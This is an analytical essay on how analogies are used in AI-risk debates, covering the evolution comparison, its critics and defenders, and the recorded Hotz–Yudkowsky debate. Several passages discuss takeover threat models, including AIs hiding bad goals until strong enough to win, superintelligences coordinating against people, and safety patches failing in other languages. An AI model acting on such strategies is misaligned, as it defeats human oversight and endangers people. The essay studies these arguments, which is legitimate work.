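An existence proof is one actual case showing that something is possible. Proponents often use human evolution as an existence proof for the claim about goals. An example with invented numbers shows how much such a proof can establish.

Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.5 to "training never produces unintended goals" and 0.5 to "it sometimes does". If it sometimes does, the listener thinks that the average chance for a given system is 0.2. The overall estimate is:

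0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

A proponent then presents a clear case of a trained system with unintended goals, which says nothing about how common such systems are. "Never" is now out of the question, so "sometimes" gets the whole probability:

1 × 0.2 = 0.2

The estimate has doubled to 0.2, but ten more cases of the same kind would not raise it further. A proponent who wants the listener to accept 0.8 needs evidence about frequency. A listener who had given "never" a probability of only 0.05 would move from 0.19 to 0.2, so existence proofs do little to change the estimates of people who already accept that something could go wrong.

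How the proponent found the case matters too. If they searched until something turned up, the listener learns only that such cases exist. If they picked one system at random and it had unintended goals, the listener also learns something about frequency. Say that the listener's 0.2 was an average of two equally likely rates, 0.1 and 0.3. A random pick is three times as likely to turn up a bad system if the rate is 0.3, so the listener should now favour that rate by three to one:

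0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25

People choose the analogies in a debate for a purpose, so listeners should normally treat them as the result of a search.

The calculation also overstates the effect of analogies, because it assumes that the case is an example of AI training. A case from animals or evolution can't completely rule out "AI training never produces unintended goals". The listener might instead lower the probability of "never" from 0.5 to 0.25, which would give an estimate of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. How far it should fall depends on how closely the other process resembles AI training, so the dispute over fit returns. A real AI system is therefore a better existence proof than any analogy.

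### Locating a disagreement

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that analogies can reveal disagreements very fast because they convey a lot of information in a few words. This sometimes happens, as with *That Alien Message*, a short story by Yudkowsky that was later animated. In it, humanity plays the part of a fast-thinking AI studying the slower beings outside its world. A reader called it a fun story but a really bad analogy, because the humans have a whole universe's computing power and can run physical experiments, whereas an AI has only what people give it, at least until it has taken over part of the world. This objection also raises a question about AI itself, which is how much a confined system could work out with limited computing power and no laboratory.

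But a long comparison can also hide the premises. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says it is hard to tell what they are claiming when the argument is "more of an extended metaphor". A critic can then list differences between the two cases without knowing which ones the argument depends on. The objection to the short story was useful because the reader could guess what the thousands of years of experiments were meant to represent.

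People can also find a disagreement quickly without an analogy. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed how hard alignment is in a written conversation organised by MIRI. About a quarter of an hour in, Ngo proposed using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people could. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do that would already have to be extremely well aligned and would be working in very dangerous territory. Ngo said at once that this seemed to be a crux for him, and by then neither man had compared AI to anything.

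About ten minutes later, Yudkowsky said by way of comparison that you can't train a system to drive red cars very well without bringing it close to being able to drive blue ones. He meant that seemingly separate abilities may rely on the same underlying skills, so an AI that can solve hard intellectual problems might also be able to plan and act in the world. Ngo responded to the argument rather than the comparison, saying that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the world. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning while behaving very little like an agent.

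The comparison with red and blue cars made Yudkowsky's claim clear enough for Ngo to answer, which is what analogies are supposed to do under this defence. But it gave Ngo no reason to believe the claim, because red and blue cars differ only in their paint, and the two men disagreed about whether proving theorems and manipulating people are nearly that similar.

### Different listeners have different sticking points

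Before MIRI published the conversation that November, Yudkowsky added a request that readers not summarise it by saying what his "main idea" or "key point" was. He explained that people have different sticking points, and that what he says changes drastically depending on what the other person already finds obvious. He used to spend his time on whether superintelligence was possible, and on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. By 2021, most of the people he met around Open Philanthropy had other doubts.

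Yudkowsky built MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in the same way. He introduces its long list of dangers as "different true things" that contradict different people's false beliefs. For instance, some people suggest building only AI that is too weak to do harm. He replies that a sponge is perfectly safe too, but making one won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. This is a fair answer to that suggestion, but the sponge might confuse a reader who had never thought of relying on weak AI.

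An analogy that answers one person's objection can look like the whole argument to everybody else. After Yudkowsky posted the Arnault comparison, some people replied that superintelligences would love us like parents. He complained that if he had argued against parental love, somebody would have told him that the solar system is large. He wanted readers to ask whether each step of an argument is valid, whatever they thought of its conclusion.

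Some of the confusion was avoidable. The person who copied the essay to LessWrong first suggested the title "Bernard Arnault won't give you $77", but Yudkowsky told them to put the conclusion about superintelligence up front. The essay was a reply to one bad argument, but readers then judged it as if it were meant to establish that conclusion. One reader asked for a new title and links to the argument it was answering, and Yudkowsky wrote a follow-up to explain how little the analogy was supposed to show.

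That listeners get stuck on different points is a reasonable explanation for why a proponent uses ants one day and a billionaire the next. But outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from evasion, because a speaker whose analogy fails can always say it was meant for somebody else. A proponent can easily address this by stating the objection before giving the analogy, and saying which of the three claims (capability, goals or control) the answer supports. The Arnault analogy supports part of the control claim, since it shows why a powerful system without any concern for people would not leave them their resources, but it has no bearing on whether training would produce such a system.

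### Replies to Barnett

Several people who answered Barnett's case against analogies thought he was asking for too much. One objected to Barnett calling his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". The commenter argued that nobody has a detailed working model of future AI, so an extrapolation like Barnett's rests on intuition and is really an indirect analogy. Like Ruthenis, the commenter preferred open analogies to hidden ones.

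This is partly right. Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past, and has to decide what to extend and in what shape. But it matters how far the trend is extended. Next year's AI systems will probably differ from this year's about as much as this year's differed from last year's, so a short extrapolation passes the test that Yudkowsky proposed for a real outside view. An extrapolation to superintelligence goes well beyond the cases it is based on, and there Barnett's method has no obvious advantage over a good analogy. Barnett was describing AI that matches and slightly exceeds human ability, which falls somewhere between next year's systems and superintelligence.

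Another reader suggested that speakers give analogies in pairs, one that fits their own view and a plausible rival, and then explain why theirs is better or where AI lies between the two. A speaker who paired the chimpanzee with the golden retriever would have to mention breeding and say whether gradient descent does something similar. That is much better than using the chimpanzee alone. Catrambone and Holyoak's finding that people learn more from two stories if they compare them offers some indirect support, although both of their stories had the same solution and rival analogies support different conclusions.

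A speaker who pairs an analogy with a rival one can pick a weak rival, such as Google Maps, which makes the pair unfair. It would be better to let someone who disagrees choose the rival.

A third commenter worried about discouraging any form of argument. If people must justify every analogy, the commenter argued, most will stop using them, even where one would have helped. Someone replied by asking whether this would matter if the permitted forms were the only valid ones. It would, because people need to come up with ideas before they can test them, and an invalid argument can suggest a good question. This is an objection to Barnett's advice only if people turn that advice into a rule.

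None of these replies addresses the possibility that an analogy illustrates a false idea well. A dispute about an essay for general readers is an example. The essay pictured the test that an AI has to pass as one shape, and the AIs that could pass it as many other shapes, some of them bizarre, each "basically just as good" at passing. A critic objected that this left out something fundamental. Gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions, so training is more likely to produce some of these AIs than others. In the critic's view, the danger is that developers don't know which training data would lead to the behaviour they want, whereas the picture suggested that they might get almost anything.

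A MIRI employee answered that the simplest solution might still be unsafe, so the bias towards simplicity did not remove the danger. The critic agreed that alignment was hard, thought it quite probable that everyone would die, and had given MIRI $1,000. But he held that the argument had to be about which solutions training favours, and that the shapes obscured this. If he was right, readers who understood the picture perfectly still came away with the wrong reason for a conclusion he shared.

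## The comparison between AI training and human evolution

Proponents' best-known argument for the claim about goals compares AI training with human evolution. Critics have disputed how well the two match for years, mostly in writing, so readers can trace what each objection led to.

### What the comparison claims

Natural selection favours genes that lead their carriers to pass on more copies of those genes, directly and through relatives. Biologists call success at this "inclusive genetic fitness". Among our ancestors, people who enjoyed rich food, wanted sex and loved their children tended to leave more descendants, so selection gave humans those desires. It did not give them a desire to spread their genes, and they did not know that genes existed. For a long time this hardly mattered, because satisfying the desires usually led to descendants. Now contraception lets people have sex without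 having children, and they can eat ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors could find.

The argument about AI goes like this:

- Natural selection kept whatever did well by one measure, and it produced minds that want other things.
- Gradient descent also keeps whatever does well by one measure, which developers choose.
- So an AI trained for X may want things that merely went along with X in training, and may pursue them at the expense of X once it has new options.

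Human evolution is a single case, so it can support the claim that an AI's preferences may differ from what it was trained for, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion. In a passage of their book that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* quotes, they call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The comparison can support this conclusion only if AI training resembles evolution in whatever separated human desires from fitness. Otherwise, the conclusion needs additional premises.

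Some of the examples are also ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares mention sucralose, a sweetener that people enjoy although it has almost no calories. But where sugar is plentiful, someone who switches to sucralose may well become healthier and have no fewer children. Contraception is a better example because it is meant to prevent births. One outside reader suspects, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, that the whole comparison "may obfuscate more than it reveals".

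### Pope: modern humans are a new training run

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, replied at length in 2023 after Yudkowsky had used the comparison in an interview. He thinks it matches up the wrong parts. In his account, humans and AI systems both learn on three levels:

| What the level does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up how learning works | The genome | The training code |
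| Stores what the system learns | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the network's adjustable numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | The activity of brain cells | Activations, the numbers a network computes for each input |

Natural selection acts almost entirely on the top level. Children do not inherit what their parents learned, so each generation has to learn the contents of the middle level again from its own surroundings. Gradient descent acts directly on the middle level.

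Proponents of the comparison treat our ancestors' world as the training environment and the modern world as the new situation in which the trained system goes wrong. Pope objects that people alive today never learned in their ancestors' world, and that each is a new copy of the same learning system, trained on different data. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does when it moves between situations, so he thinks the comparison makes trained systems look less stable than they are.

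Pope explains the desire for ice cream in the same way. Nobody is born with it, but when a child eats some, the brain's reward circuits respond and the child wants more. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often train the reward system too and don't know exactly what it rewards.

Contraception fits his account less well. Someone can decide to use it without ever having been rewarded for using it, because they want sex, do not want a child and understand what it does. Their existing desires lead them to choose a new option, which is what proponents expect to happen with AI.

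A commenter in another discussion of the book's argument accepted that learning within a lifetime is the better match for AI training, but still worried that a designer with complete control over the rewards could be surprised by the results. The commenter imagined a designer called Ev, who sets out 100,000 years ago to build humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning system and chooses sensible rewards: pain for injuries, pleasure for sweet food, an urge to explore. She watches them on the savannah, makes adjustments and then leaves them alone. When she returns, people are exploring video games indoors, arranging their lives around the position of Jupiter and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

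This is a much better argument than the original, since it survives Pope's objection. But it depends on Ev going away. The commenter thinks people will eventually let some AIs act and invent things without detailed supervision, but a developer in Ev's position who kept watching could change the rewards when the first person stayed indoors with a video game. It is also unclear how far Ev could have avoided being surprised, since the commenter allows that, with hindsight, Ev ought to have seen it coming.

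The original dispute was about which period of human history counts as training. In the version with Ev, the question is whether developers can predict what a set of rewards will make an AI want in situations that neither they nor the AI has encountered. Developers can test this on AI systems by writing down a prediction before training and checking it afterwards.

### Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu: genes and parameters

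Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). They argue that natural selection has only coarse control over what an animal wants, because it can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust every parameter in the network that produces an AI's behaviour.

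They compare evolution to training one program that then trains a network. Someone who knew only the first program's purpose would have trouble predicting the network's quirks. That doesn't mean the network would be hard to predict for someone who had trained it directly and knew the data. They too consider learning within a lifetime the closer match to AI training. Their example is a person who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. That person will very probably think so as well, so in this case "you do get what you train for".

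The example shows that upbringing can instil a value. But it describes a person who stays among people who share that value, whereas proponents worry about what happens after training ends. A MIRI employee described children who learn to appear obedient and avoid punishment, then live by quite different values after they leave home. People of both kinds exist, and neither example shows how many AIs would be of each kind.

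Developers have one advantage over parents in that they choose what to reward. The human brain's rewards are largely fixed, and they include some pleasure in cheating and in humiliating other people, which parents have to work against. Even when developers choose the rewards, though, an AI may behave well in tests without having good goals.

In another thread, a sceptic asked what the comparison with evolution had ever predicted about neural networks apart from disaster. Defenders listed parallels. For instance, a network that learns a second task often loses the first, and a species that moves to a new environment often loses structures it no longer needs. The sceptic replied that developers usually lower the learning rate, which is how much each step of gradient descent changes the network, as training goes on, and saw nothing like this in evolution. A defender answered that complex organisms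 tend to have lower mutation rates, so someone clever could have predicted it. Both remarks about learning rates may be correct, but the dispute over how well the comparison fits got no closer to the question of what an AI will want.

One point in that thread was more useful. A single mutation can set off a very long chain of events, from the folding of a protein to the growth of a brain. The networks developers mostly use have to reach each output in relatively few steps, so gradient descent favours solutions that a network can compute quickly. The sceptic concluded that we shouldn't expect evolution and gradient descent to find the same kinds of solution. This is relevant to the dispute over the essay with the shapes, because the underlying question there was what kinds of system training favours.

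### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately. He suggested animal breeding instead. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond that range.

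An essay in favour of the breeding comparison notes that dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. People who bred dogs for good behaviour seem to have changed what the animals feel as well as what they do. But the essay also describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that design better owners for themselves and have no further use for us.

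A critic asked in an online discussion why Yudkowsky and Soares's book had not answered Christiano. The MIRI employee replied with an analogy to tigers, while warning that this was largely a personal view. Tigers can be bright orange and still be hard for deer to see, because deer can hardly tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to spot, but didn't constrain their colour in ways the prey don't notice. The employee argued that developers likewise select only for what they check, and that an AI can vary in far more ways than a dog. Even dog breeders, who start from a familiar animal and know what they want, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

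Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) has better examples than human evolution, because in them somebody chose what to select for. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae rather than breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. A breeder who knows this can select whole coops instead of single hens, so the examples leave open whether such surprises are avoidable. For AI, the question is whether developers will think of the traits that matter before those traits do damage.

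Davis's optimist adds that gradient descent gives much finer control than breeding, since nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, as language models do. That is true, but the example concerns an ability, and it supports optimism about goals only if training controls motives as finely as it controls language.

Another defender of the evolution comparison thought that the breeding analogy left out the most important part, which is what happens after training. Humans went from being able to change little in their world to being able to change almost everything, and so found many new ways to satisfy their desires. An AI that went from answering questions to being able to take over a country would undergo the same kind of change, and nobody can test beforehand how it would behave. Giving it power gradually wouldn't show this, because a disloyal general given one battalion at a time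 would behave himself until he had enough of them. Nor would a staged test, because a man told that he was emperor of the galaxy wouldn't believe it.

This is a good reply, because the inference depends on the AI being able to do without people, and no breeder has ever given a dog that power. But the commenter went too far in calling it "essentially guaranteed" that a powerful AI would find better ways to satisfy its preferences without human oversight. If the AI wanted people to keep their say, getting rid of them would not satisfy it. New options would make an AI more dangerous if its goals differed from ours, but they do not show that its goals would differ.

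The emperor analogy also makes the claim about testing sound more certain than it is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that nobody can simply switch off Microsoft, yet Microsoft could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect developers to notice and correct problems during that time. A proponent can reply with MIRI's point that an AI able to plan would wait. So the two sides disagree about whether an AI with bad goals would reveal them before it was strong enough to win, and neither the analogy with a general nor the one with Microsoft can settle that.

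### MacAskill's objections and Gillen's reconstruction

The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed the book soon after it came out. He takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, and in an interview put it at between 1 and 10 per cent. He thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for showing that training for something does not guarantee you get it when conditions change, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

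His most basic reason is that evolution was not trying to produce beings that would go on maximising their fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He adds that developers can do several things that evolution could not:

- watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail
- shape a particular mind throughout its training, instead of picking among randomly varied genomes
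- look inside the network with interpretability tools, though these give only a partial view
- train against a general desire to gain power or make copies of itself, which evolution strongly rewarded

Jeremy Gillen, who defends the book's argument, replied that MacAskill had summarised it wrongly. MacAskill took the comparison with evolution to support the conclusion by itself. Gillen reconstructed the chapter as a series of premises, and the comparison supports only the first:

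1. The link between how developers train an AI and what it ends up wanting is complicated, and nobody understands it well.
2. Some of the resulting flaws are hard to spot.
3. Some of them are hard to patch.
4. Some appear only late, after the AI has learned and thought a great deal, after it has reflected on itself and made corrections, or after it has built new AIs.

Gillen concludes from the first premise only that alignment is not a job for fools. He needs all four premises to conclude that removing every flaw is unrealistically hard with anything like present knowledge. He notes that the book itself says the situation would be different if all the complications appeared early and had easy solutions.

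Some invented numbers show how much depends on the later premises. Let s be the chance that developers spot a given flaw, and p the chance that their patch holds once they have spotted it. The chance that the flaw remains is:

1 − s × p

If both are 0.9, this comes to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Now suppose that there are ten such flaws and that success with one makes no difference to the others. The chance that at least one remains is:

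1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

If developers were much more careful, so that s and p were both 0.99, the figure would fall to about 0.18. The comparison with evolution gives us a reason to expect flaws, but no estimate of s or p, and the answer swings from 88 to 18 per cent depending on them. (The sum also treats every remaining flaw as equally bad, which MacAskill would dispute, since he distinguishes AIs that are imperfectly aligned from AIs that are catastrophically misaligned.)

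MacAskill's list makes more sense alongside Gillen's premises. Watching the AI and looking inside it are ways of spotting flaws, while shaping it and training against a desire for power are ways of patching them. Gillen says this too, but thinks the strange behaviour of current AI systems shows that these methods are not yet working well. He also complains that MacAskill ignored the flaws that appear late. But by Gillen's own account, the chapter supports the second premise only briefly, with examples, and the third not at all. A reviewer could easily conclude that its argument depends mainly on the comparison with evolution.

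Gillen said that the comparison concerned a single training run, by which he meant gradient descent on a fixed set of data, with nobody looking at the results and making changes along the way. One reader replied that very few people would read the book that way. The reader did not remember the book drawing that distinction, or carefully discussing what happens when developers do look and adjust. If the argument was so narrow, the reader said, the book needed to connect it to how companies really train AI. Gillen did not remember such a discussion either, but he thought a general audience could work it out for themselves once they accepted that flaws are hard to find and patches often fail.

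*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the stronger case about the book, but Gillen gives the more useful account of the argument. People who come to a popular book for an explanation will mostly remember the vivid comparison. The reviewer was disappointed not to find a detailed account of how modern AI works and why present safety efforts would fail. Gillen's four premises identify what we need to investigate to find out whether the conclusion is true, and MacAskill's objections are much more effective against the second and third premises than against the comparison.

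MacAskill's review persuaded Gillen at first, and he spent a day writing out the best version of the opposing view before deciding where he disagreed with it. He also changed the title of his post when the reader called it too aggressive.

### Bensinger and Harms

Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thought these tools very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He denied that the book argues from "evolution failed to align us" to "we will fail to align AI". He said evolution illustrates the narrower point that there is a complicated link, dependent on accidents, between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants once it has become much smarter. He added that evolution had helped researchers notice this in the first place.

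He then made the argument without relying on evolution. He argued that selecting minds for success tends to produce a mixture of drives that happen to combine to produce success in training, and that current AI systems show signs of such a mixture. He added that when companies fix a problem, they tend to suppress the symptom and leave the cause in place. He gives the example of researchers who carefully train a model to stay within certain limits, which then fail when someone writes to it in Portuguese.

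This version is easier to dispute productively. Without having to discuss the ice cream example, a critic can ask how often such patches fail, whether the failures are becoming rarer, and whether failing in Portuguese reflects unwanted drives or just too little training in Portuguese. MacAskill answered that none of Bensinger's points showed that a takeover was overwhelmingly likely. He also asked how anyone who believes, as MIRI does, that current safety work is useful but insufficient could be so confident that it would remain insufficient, even with help from AIs of roughly human ability.

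Much of the rest of their exchange was about a misunderstanding that the comparison with evolution did not cause and a better analogy would not have prevented. Bensinger had read MacAskill as opposing government monitoring of the computing power used for AI and wanting companies to reach superintelligence as soon as possible. MacAskill said he held neither view, and Bensinger apologised. Other people joined in to discuss whose summary had been less fair.

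Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agreed with MacAskill that the comparison is useful but limited, and that evolution wasn't trying to make humans pursue fitness in new environments. He also accepted that developers could train an AI to cope fairly well with a change of situation, but asked whether they would. In his view, people like him and people like MacAskill differ largely in how incompetent they expect other people to be.

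Harms listed his minimum requirements for a plan to build human-level AI. Developers should choose a fairly simple goal that would not cause a catastrophe if the AI pursued it with far more power than expected. They should train the AI to pursue that goal in many environments, including hostile ones, suspecting that it has learned something else. They should then test it in strange new situations and start from scratch if it fails. He predicted that the first company to build such an AI will not put much effort into this kind of robustness, and he offered to bet on it.

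His reply found a crux that the earlier replies had missed. MacAskill lists measures that developers can take, and these lower the risk only as far as developers take them. In the invented calculation, whether s and p will be nearer 0.9 or 0.99 depends a lot on how companies behave under competitive pressure, which nobody could have learned by studying natural selection or gradient descent.

Harms also gave up his belief that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real chance to take power from people would cause a catastrophe. MacAskill's distinction between imperfect and catastrophic misalignment led him to reconsider corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that was nearly corrigible might let its developers fix the remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. Harms still thinks that companies would need to be far more cautious than they are now to reach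 that point.

### How a dispute over fit reached a crux

Davis's dialogue follows the whole argument from the comparison to a disagreement about AI. Doomimir, the pessimist, promises empirical evidence and cites human evolution. Simplicia, the optimist, complains that she has heard the same analogy for fifteen years and had hoped for evidence about AI. They argue about whether the study of neural networks counts as science. Doomimir says he uses evolution because it is our only example of an outer selection process producing a general intelligence.

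The conversation improves when Doomimir and Simplicia discuss particular cases. Doomimir accepts that the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on inputs up to a huge number would probably also work on larger ones, so training can, at least sometimes, determine behaviour beyond the training data. Simplicia accepts that the insects and hens in Doomimir's examples turned out differently from what the breeders wanted. Neither now holds the simple view that the other had been attacking. They agree that the result depends on the method, the training data and the new situation.

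Simplicia then explains why she expects AI to turn out better than evolution did. Natural selection gave very little guidance, she argues, because it favored any drives that happened to keep genes surviving. Developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves much less room for strange drives. She thinks the simplest system that fits those examples may really be the helpful assistant it appears to be. Doomimir answers that it appears helpful because developers selected it for appearing helpful to them. Cotra had described the same disagreement without referring to evolution.

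Near the end, Doomimir puts his view in terms of information. Each bit of information halves the number of remaining possibilities. If a future that humans survive requires developers to specify 100 bits of the AI's goals, a random choice would succeed about once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or once in 1.3 × 10³⁰. (He calls this a trillion trillion trillionth, which would take about 120 bits.) He grants that present methods may supply a few bits. If n is the number of bits needed and t the number that training supplies, his reasoning gives a chance of success of about:

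2^−(n − t)

With n = 100 and t = 5, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹, so further progress of this kind would make no visible difference. With n = 10 and t = 8, it is one in four, and two more bits would solve the problem. Simplicia replies that their crux may be how narrow the target is. She compares the problem to Doomimir's own example of a hopeless task, reconstructing a lost Shakespeare play, and asks how much it would matter if the reconstruction were good but inexact, but Doomimir refuses to continue.

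By this point, the argument no longer depends on evolution. The formula also separates two disagreements, one about n and one about t. MacAskill's remark about aiming a gun concerns t: you can't infer much about your chance of hitting a target you aim at from the fact that most directions you could fire in would miss. Harms agreed that the large number of possible goals is not an argument by itself, and said that it needs the further premise that developers aim only weakly. On n, Yudkowsky has said that he is not asking for perfect alignment, only for good reason to believe that a useful AI will not kill everyone. That target is presumably wider than getting all of human values exactly right, though nobody knows by how much.

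Davis wrote both characters and could make them find a crux whenever he liked, so the dialogue is weak evidence that real opponents would find one. Not all of his readers agreed that he had found the right crux. One thought that Simplicia should have asked what the behaviour of recent AI systems implies about the pessimists' theory of how minds work. Another asked whether a merely plausible hope that the target is wide could justify building such an AI. In a further comment written in her voice, Simplicia raises a separate crux about timing. She accepts much of Doomimir's view of the long run, but says that AIs may do a great deal of useful work before anyone builds a superintelligence whose goals have to be exactly right.

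### How much the exchange clarified

The objections were worth making because, in each case, someone granted part of the objection and restated the argument to allow for it. Pope's objection led to a version of the argument with a designer who chooses the rewards, MacAskill's prompted Gillen to separate his four premises, and Harms turned a list of tools into a question about the people using them.

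Much of the rest was repetition. In 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu largely repeated Pope's 2023 point about the genome, and they did not answer the reply that a designer with full control over the rewards could still be surprised. Christiano's suggestion about breeding was already familiar when the book was published, but the book did not answer it. People also kept proposing closer matches for AI training, including breeding, childhood and the brain, as if the right one would settle the matter. The essay about dogs, which defends two of these comparisons, ends by saying that arguing over which is best may distract from studying gradient descent itself.

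| Disanalogy | Claim about AI that it exposes | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern people learn their desires afresh, while a trained AI may stop learning | Whether an AI's goals remain stable when it gets new options | Behaviour of AI systems in unfamiliar situations with no further training |
| Selection changes genes, while gradient descent changes every parameter | Whether training controls motives as precisely as it controls behaviour | Predictions, written down before training, of what a system will pursue |
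| Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, while an AI has concepts of human values | Whether training makes an AI act on those concepts | Tests in which the intended goal and a likely proxy call for different actions |
| Breeders choose what to select for, while evolution has no plan | Whether developers will think of every trait that matters | Searches for harmful traits in systems that have passed all the usual tests |
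| Developers can test an AI before they give it power | Whether a weak system's behaviour predicts a strong one's | How well findings about one generation of AI hold for the next |
| Developers can inspect an AI and correct it | How often they spot flaws, and how often patches last | The share of known flaws that return after a fix |
| Developers want the AI to behave well in new conditions | Whether companies will take enough care | What companies do when a model fails a test shortly before release |
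| Humans missed one exact target, while a safe AI may have a wider one | How close an AI's goals must be to the intended ones | Whether slightly misaligned systems accept correction as they become more capable |

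## How analogies were used in recorded debates, 2023–2025

People who argue in writing can take a day to think about a reply, as Gillen did. In a live conversation they have a few seconds, and an analogy is often the quickest thing to reach for. Transcripts and notes of recorded conversations show what happened after each comparison. There were three common outcomes:

- The speakers stalled in a dispute over fit.
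- They moved on without resolving anything.
- They reached the claim about AI that the analogy was meant to support, whether or not they then agreed about it.

The sample is small and far from random. Most of the evidence comes from two 2023 conversations with Yudkowsky. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel moderated one and interviewed him in the other, so any pattern may reflect the habits of two or three people.

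### Hotz against Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer famous for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes in August 2023. Hotz accepted that an AI could improve itself and that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he thought it an extraordinary claim that an AI could go critical on a server farm and kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't have to happen that fast, as long as AI ended up far enough ahead of people.

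Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, took notes on the debate almost minute by minute. He wrote that such discussions often wander through 10 to 20 metaphors, anchors and talking points, mostly variations on the same moves. He thought this was worth doing once but not very productive after that. The table lists seven comparisons from the debate. The outcomes are a matter of judgement.

| Minute | Comparison | Reply | Outcome |
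|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Hotz: if aliens turned up, we would be dead | It depends on the aliens | Reached the claim |
| 21 | Hotz: corporations and governments are already superintelligences | People can often point out their mistakes | Stalled on fit |
| 24 | Hotz: with practice, the public could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess | No group of people could beat the best chess program | Reached the claim |
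| 26 | Yudkowsky: people are planets, and some AIs will be suns | Why would the suns work together? | Reached the claim |
| 67 | Hotz: humanity has come through worse than Covid | Has it ever fended off an alien invasion? | Stalled on fit |
| 79 | Yudkowsky: bacteria show that self-copying machines are possible | Why would an AI use biology instead of silicon? | Moved on |
| 89 | Yudkowsky: hoping to play AIs off against each other is like designing a perpetual motion machine | None, as the debate was ending | Moved on |

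Asked about aliens, Yudkowsky gave unknown ones about a 5 per cent chance of being nice. Hotz said he had only meant that they would be able to kill us, and that he hadn't expected this to be controversial. He agreed that people would be in trouble against minds billions of times smarter than humanity. Although Hotz had not intended it, the question helped them separate what a stronger mind could do from what it would want, and they found that they agreed about the first when the mind was that much smarter.

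The comparison with corporations stalled because Hotz and Yudkowsky meant different things by "superintelligence". Hotz pointed out that a corporation can do things no single person can. Yudkowsky held that something isn't a superintelligence if people can spot its mistakes. A corporation meets only the first standard, so they could have kept disagreeing without disputing any fact about corporations or AI.

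Hotz and Yudkowsky made more progress with a chess analogy. In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, won a game against members of the public who voted on each move over the internet. Hotz thought the public would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no number of people, however much they practised, could beat the program Stockfish 15. They disagreed about whether many weaker minds add up to a stronger one, which matters if people hope to contain a superintelligence by working together. Chess is weak evidence, though, because a crowd that votes on moves can't divide up the work as a company can.

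Yudkowsky's closing analogy, to a perpetual motion machine, most needed a reply. An inventor can keep adding gears until nobody can find the flaw, but the machine still won't work, for a reason much simpler than its design. He argued that, likewise, if none of a group of superintelligences wants people to live and be free, no clever arrangement of them will produce that result. But the law against perpetual motion holds for every gear, whereas sceptics dispute his premise about the AIs' goals, that none of them would care about people. One viewer objected that this premise was far from obvious to the people working on alignment.

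### How they reached the prisoner's dilemma

Twenty-six minutes into the debate with Hotz, Yudkowsky compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons, and other AIs to suns. He said the suns would work together against us, and that no number of planets and moons could beat a sun. About a minute and a half later, Hotz questioned the premise that the AIs would work together, pointing out that humans fight wars with one another. He didn't dispute the relative strengths of the suns and the planets and moons.

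This became the main question almost an hour later. At 46 minutes, Yudkowsky said that sufficiently smart agents would agree not to fight unless the fight would end in extermination. At 50 minutes, Hotz asked how AIs made of enormous, unreadable tables of numbers would manage to cooperate. They left the subject and returned to it at 82 minutes, and two minutes later Hotz called it the whole crux. The metaphor had revealed the premise, but Hotz's direct questions made it precise.

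He put the question in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With invented payoffs, A's first, it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

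Computer programs may be able to cooperate if they can read each other's code before they choose. Suppose each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Researchers have shown that two such programs can find the proof and cooperate. They can't find one for a program that always defects, so they defect too, and nobody can exploit them.

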